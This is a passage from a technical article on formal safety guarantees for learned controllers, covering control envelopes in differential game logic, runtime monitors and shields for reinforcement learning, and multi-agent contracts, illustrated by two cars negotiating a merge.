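A proof needs only one winning strategy, and a learned controller would rarely match that strategy exactly. Engineers therefore look for a control envelope, which contains all the choices that preserve the guarantee. Kabra and colleagues represent an envelope by a subvalue map, which assigns each step a formula describing states from which the player can still win the rest of the game. The player may make a choice only if it leads to a state where the next step's formula is true.

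We can read their example as a car moving away from a wall. Let x be its distance from the wall in metres, v its speed away from the wall in m/s, and a the amount by which it can change its speed. The car plays Angel and wants x > 0 after every round:

`(((v:=v+a)* ∪ (v:=v−1; a:=*)); {x′=v}ᵈ)×`

In each round, the car either adds a to its speed as often as it likes, or lowers its speed by 1 and picks a new value for a. The opponent then decides how long the car moves, and whether there is another round. The map gives these conditions:

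| Choice | The map permits it when |
|---|---|
| add a to the speed, any number of times | x > 0, and either v ≥ 0 or a > 0 |
| lower the speed by 1, then pick a new a | x > 0 and v ≥ 1 |

Suppose x = 1, v = 0.5 and a = 0. The map permits the first choice, because the speed stays at 0.5 and the car keeps moving away from the wall. It forbids lowering the speed, because v would become −0.5 and the opponent could wait 2 seconds until the car reached the wall. At v = 1.5, the map permits both choices, and the controller can pick whichever saves fuel or feels smoother.

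Kabra and colleagues require a map to permit at least one choice in every state it counts as winning, because a map that forbade everything would rule out unsafe choices but leave the controller unable to act. They also look for maps that a computer can check quickly enough to use while the system runs.

### Monitors and proofs about networks

A runtime monitor enforces the envelope. When the learned controller proposes a choice, the monitor puts the current speeds and distances into the map's formula. If the formula is false, the monitor replaces the choice with a permitted one, such as braking.

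Kabra and colleagues express the monitor's safety as another dGL formula. In the new game, the opponent makes the controller's choices as well as its own, but the controller's choices must pass the monitor's tests. The protected player still wins, so the monitor works with any controller, even one trained to cause a crash.

ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, derives monitors from verified models. These monitors can check the model's physical assumptions by testing whether the model allows the change between successive sensor readings. If the car ahead brakes harder than the proof assumed, the readings no longer fit the model and the monitor can trigger an emergency response. By then the assumption has failed, so the response may come too late. The monitor also can't correct a distance that the sensors have measured wrongly.

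In 2024, Samuel Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer showed how to check a neural network before deployment instead. Their method turns the envelope into a condition on the network's inputs and outputs. A verification tool tries to prove that the network meets this condition for every relevant input. If it succeeds, the existing proof about the envelope guarantees safety indefinitely.

They applied the method to a standard aircraft collision avoidance benchmark, in which neural networks advise pilots to climb or descend. They proved the networks safe in some scenarios, and in others they found unsafe advisories and identified all the regions where these occurred. Measuring average performance in simulation could easily miss such regions.

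A monitor works with any network but sometimes has to override it. A proof about the network removes the need for overrides, but the designer has to repeat it after every retraining. Both approaches can reuse the proof about the vehicle's motion.

### Shields for several learners

A shield is a monitor that restricts an agent's actions both during and after training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests one in a small grid world, where an agent must reach a goal while an adversary tries to catch it. The shield assumes worst-case behaviour from the adversary. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary, because it didn't have to learn to escape by trial and error. In another grid world, an agent without a shield earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into lava throughout training.

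So a worst-case shield doesn't always prevent an agent from doing its task. But at the merge, it would force A to yield.

With several agents, a shield that works alone may not exist. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) study a line of cars in which each must stay within 200 m of the car ahead without hitting it. A car can't prevent the car behind from hitting it, and once hit, it stops and can no longer control the gap in front, so no shield of its own can guarantee that gap.

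The problem disappears if each car can assume that the car behind won't hit it, which that car's shield guarantees. B needs the same assumption about car C when B brakes at the merge. The argument isn't circular, because each car relies only on those further back and the last car has no car behind it. The cars don't have to communicate. In two case studies, computing a separate shield for each agent took seconds instead of hours.

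*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) also allows agents to rely on each other in both directions. Its first example has the same structure as the merge when both cars decide at once. Each of two agents chooses 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. If a shield must guarantee safety whatever the other agent does, it can permit only 0. The paper solves this with a contract that gives each agent an obligation. If agent 2 must always choose 0, agent 1's shield can permit both options without allowing (1, 1).

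Before training begins, a computer checks each contract by searching for a set of permitted actions for each agent. Every combination of these actions must be safe and lead to a state where suitable sets exist again. The agents can then act independently without breaking the contract.

In one of the six test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without a contract, its shield must keep it out of the doorways, because the others might step off their plates. Once a contract obliges them to stay, the runner can go through. In three of the environments, including this one, separate shields for the chosen safety goal don't exist without a contract. In the other three they do, but contracts led to higher rewards, close to those under a single central shield.

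*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also reports that, with the better of two designs, agents with individual shields had no collisions and still performed well at reaching their targets.

The agents in Adalat and colleagues' experiments all work for a common reward, and one designer supplies every shield. The shields also rely on models with finitely many states, whereas dGL can reason about continuous motion directly.

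### A monitor in only one car

For a zero-sum guarantee, A's maker can install everything the proof requires, because the envelope restricts only A. The cooperative case in dGLsc needs a run that meets both goals, which depends on the moves of both cars, so its envelope contains pairs of choices. A's monitor can check whether a safe pair is still possible, but it can't block B's choice.

Installing half of a contract can be worse than having no contract. Suppose the cars decide simultaneously. A's maker adopts the contract "B always yields", while B's maker adopts "A always yields". Both contracts pass the check that Adalat and colleagues describe, but the monitors don't fit together:

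| What the makers install | A may | B may | Can both go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst-case monitors | yield | yield | no |
| both halves of "B always yields" | yield or go | yield | no |
| both halves of "A always yields" | yield | yield or go | no |
| each maker's half of its own contract | yield or go | yield or go | yes |

In the last row, the cars may crash even though each obeys its own monitor. Neither maker would find this fault by testing its car with copies that have both halves of the same contract.

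### A shared standard

The makers could avoid this conflict by adopting the same contract, such as one in which lane priority determines which car yields. IEEE 2846 only lists assumptions to consider in safety models, so the shared contract would have to go further and specify what each car's monitor must enforce.

A shared duty also lets designers use the existing tools. Suppose A has priority, the cars take turns as in the original merge game, and the standard forbids B to go once A has gone:

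`(a:=0 ∪ a:=1); (b:=0 ∪ (?a=0; b:=1))ᵈ`

The test belongs to B, so B loses if it tries to go once A has gone. With `a=1 ∧ b=0` as A's goal, the dGL formula was false for the original merge but is now true. B's maker has to prove that B can always fulfil its duty. B can do so because it can still stop when it has to choose.

The formula gives A no protection if B breaks the rule, because A then wins by default even if the real cars crash.

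A good standard would let makers change their software independently. In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) develop contracts that allow this for teams of learned agents. Each contract specifies a task, a time limit and a required probability of success, but not which agent must do the task, so one agent can replace another without changes to the rest of the team. On three benchmarks, their teams succeeded in every final test.

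Their method is harder to apply to traffic because it assumes that agents without a current task can idle without interfering with the others, which a car on a motorway cannot do. A high success rate in tests is also a weaker guarantee than a shield that rules out unsafe actions.

A standard's main weakness is its coverage. Pedestrians, human drivers and older cars won't have the required monitor, and A may not be able to tell from the outside whether B has one.

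### A message that binds the sender

B could tell A that it will yield. B must send this message only after its monitor has ruled out going, so that A can rely on a restriction that is already in force. B's maker can arrange this because it controls both the monitor and the transmitter.

The promise also needs a time limit, or B might have to wait forever if A broke down. In the original example, A decides at 2 seconds, reaches the merge at 4 seconds and clears it at 5. To avoid entering while A is still there, B must promise to stay out until at least 5 seconds, with an extra margin if the cars' clocks differ.

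A timed promise may also delay B less than stopping would. At 2 seconds, B is 20 m from the merge, so it only has to average less than 6.7 m/s over the next 3 seconds. It can slow down and follow A through.

A still has to know that the sender has a working monitor. A digital signature can show which manufacturer's car sent the message, but not whether its monitor works. Messages therefore need a standard and someone to certify the cars. Unlike a standard alone, they let A find out whether this particular car has committed itself, and A can yield if it receives no message.

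### Falling back in time

As a safeguard, A's maker can install a monitor without anyone else's help. The monitor makes A yield just before it would leave the region where it has a zero-sum winning strategy for "no crash".

Brorholt and colleagues describe a similar earlier method, model-predictive shielding, which simulates the learned controller's next step and carries it out only if a backup controller could still keep the system safe afterwards. The method assumes a deterministic environment, so the simulation must predict exactly what will happen. A monitor based on a dGL winning region doesn't need an exact prediction.

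This fallback doesn't always force A to yield. A's last chance to stop comes 10 m before the merge, when it needs 2 more seconds to reach the merge and clear it. Suppose B has been braking at 5 m/s² for some time before that moment. In the worst case, it now accelerates at 2 m/s², up to a maximum speed of 10 m/s:

| B has been braking for | B's distance from the merge | B's speed | Furthest B can travel in 2 s | A can safely go |
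|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 10.6 m | 7.5 m/s | 18.4 m | no |
| 1 s | 12.5 m | 5 m/s | 14 m | no |
| 1.25 s | 13.9 m | 3.75 m/s | 11.5 m | yes |

If B brakes early enough, it can no longer reach the merge in time, even if it later tries to. A can then go first without relying on B to cooperate, as long as the assumed limits on B's speed and acceleration are correct.

The fallback is therefore a sensible minimum for any car that relies on cooperation, but it doesn't determine which car brakes first. If both cars have the same monitor and each waits for the other to slow down, both stop. A standard or a message can settle which car goes first, while the fallback protects A as long as A can still stop.

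Some situations leave no time to fall back. In the RSS example, a car that keeps a gap of 31.5 m is already outside its zero-sum winning region if the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s². Its monitor can make it drop back to a longer gap, but until then its safety depends on how the driver ahead brakes. Other cars may also move into the space.
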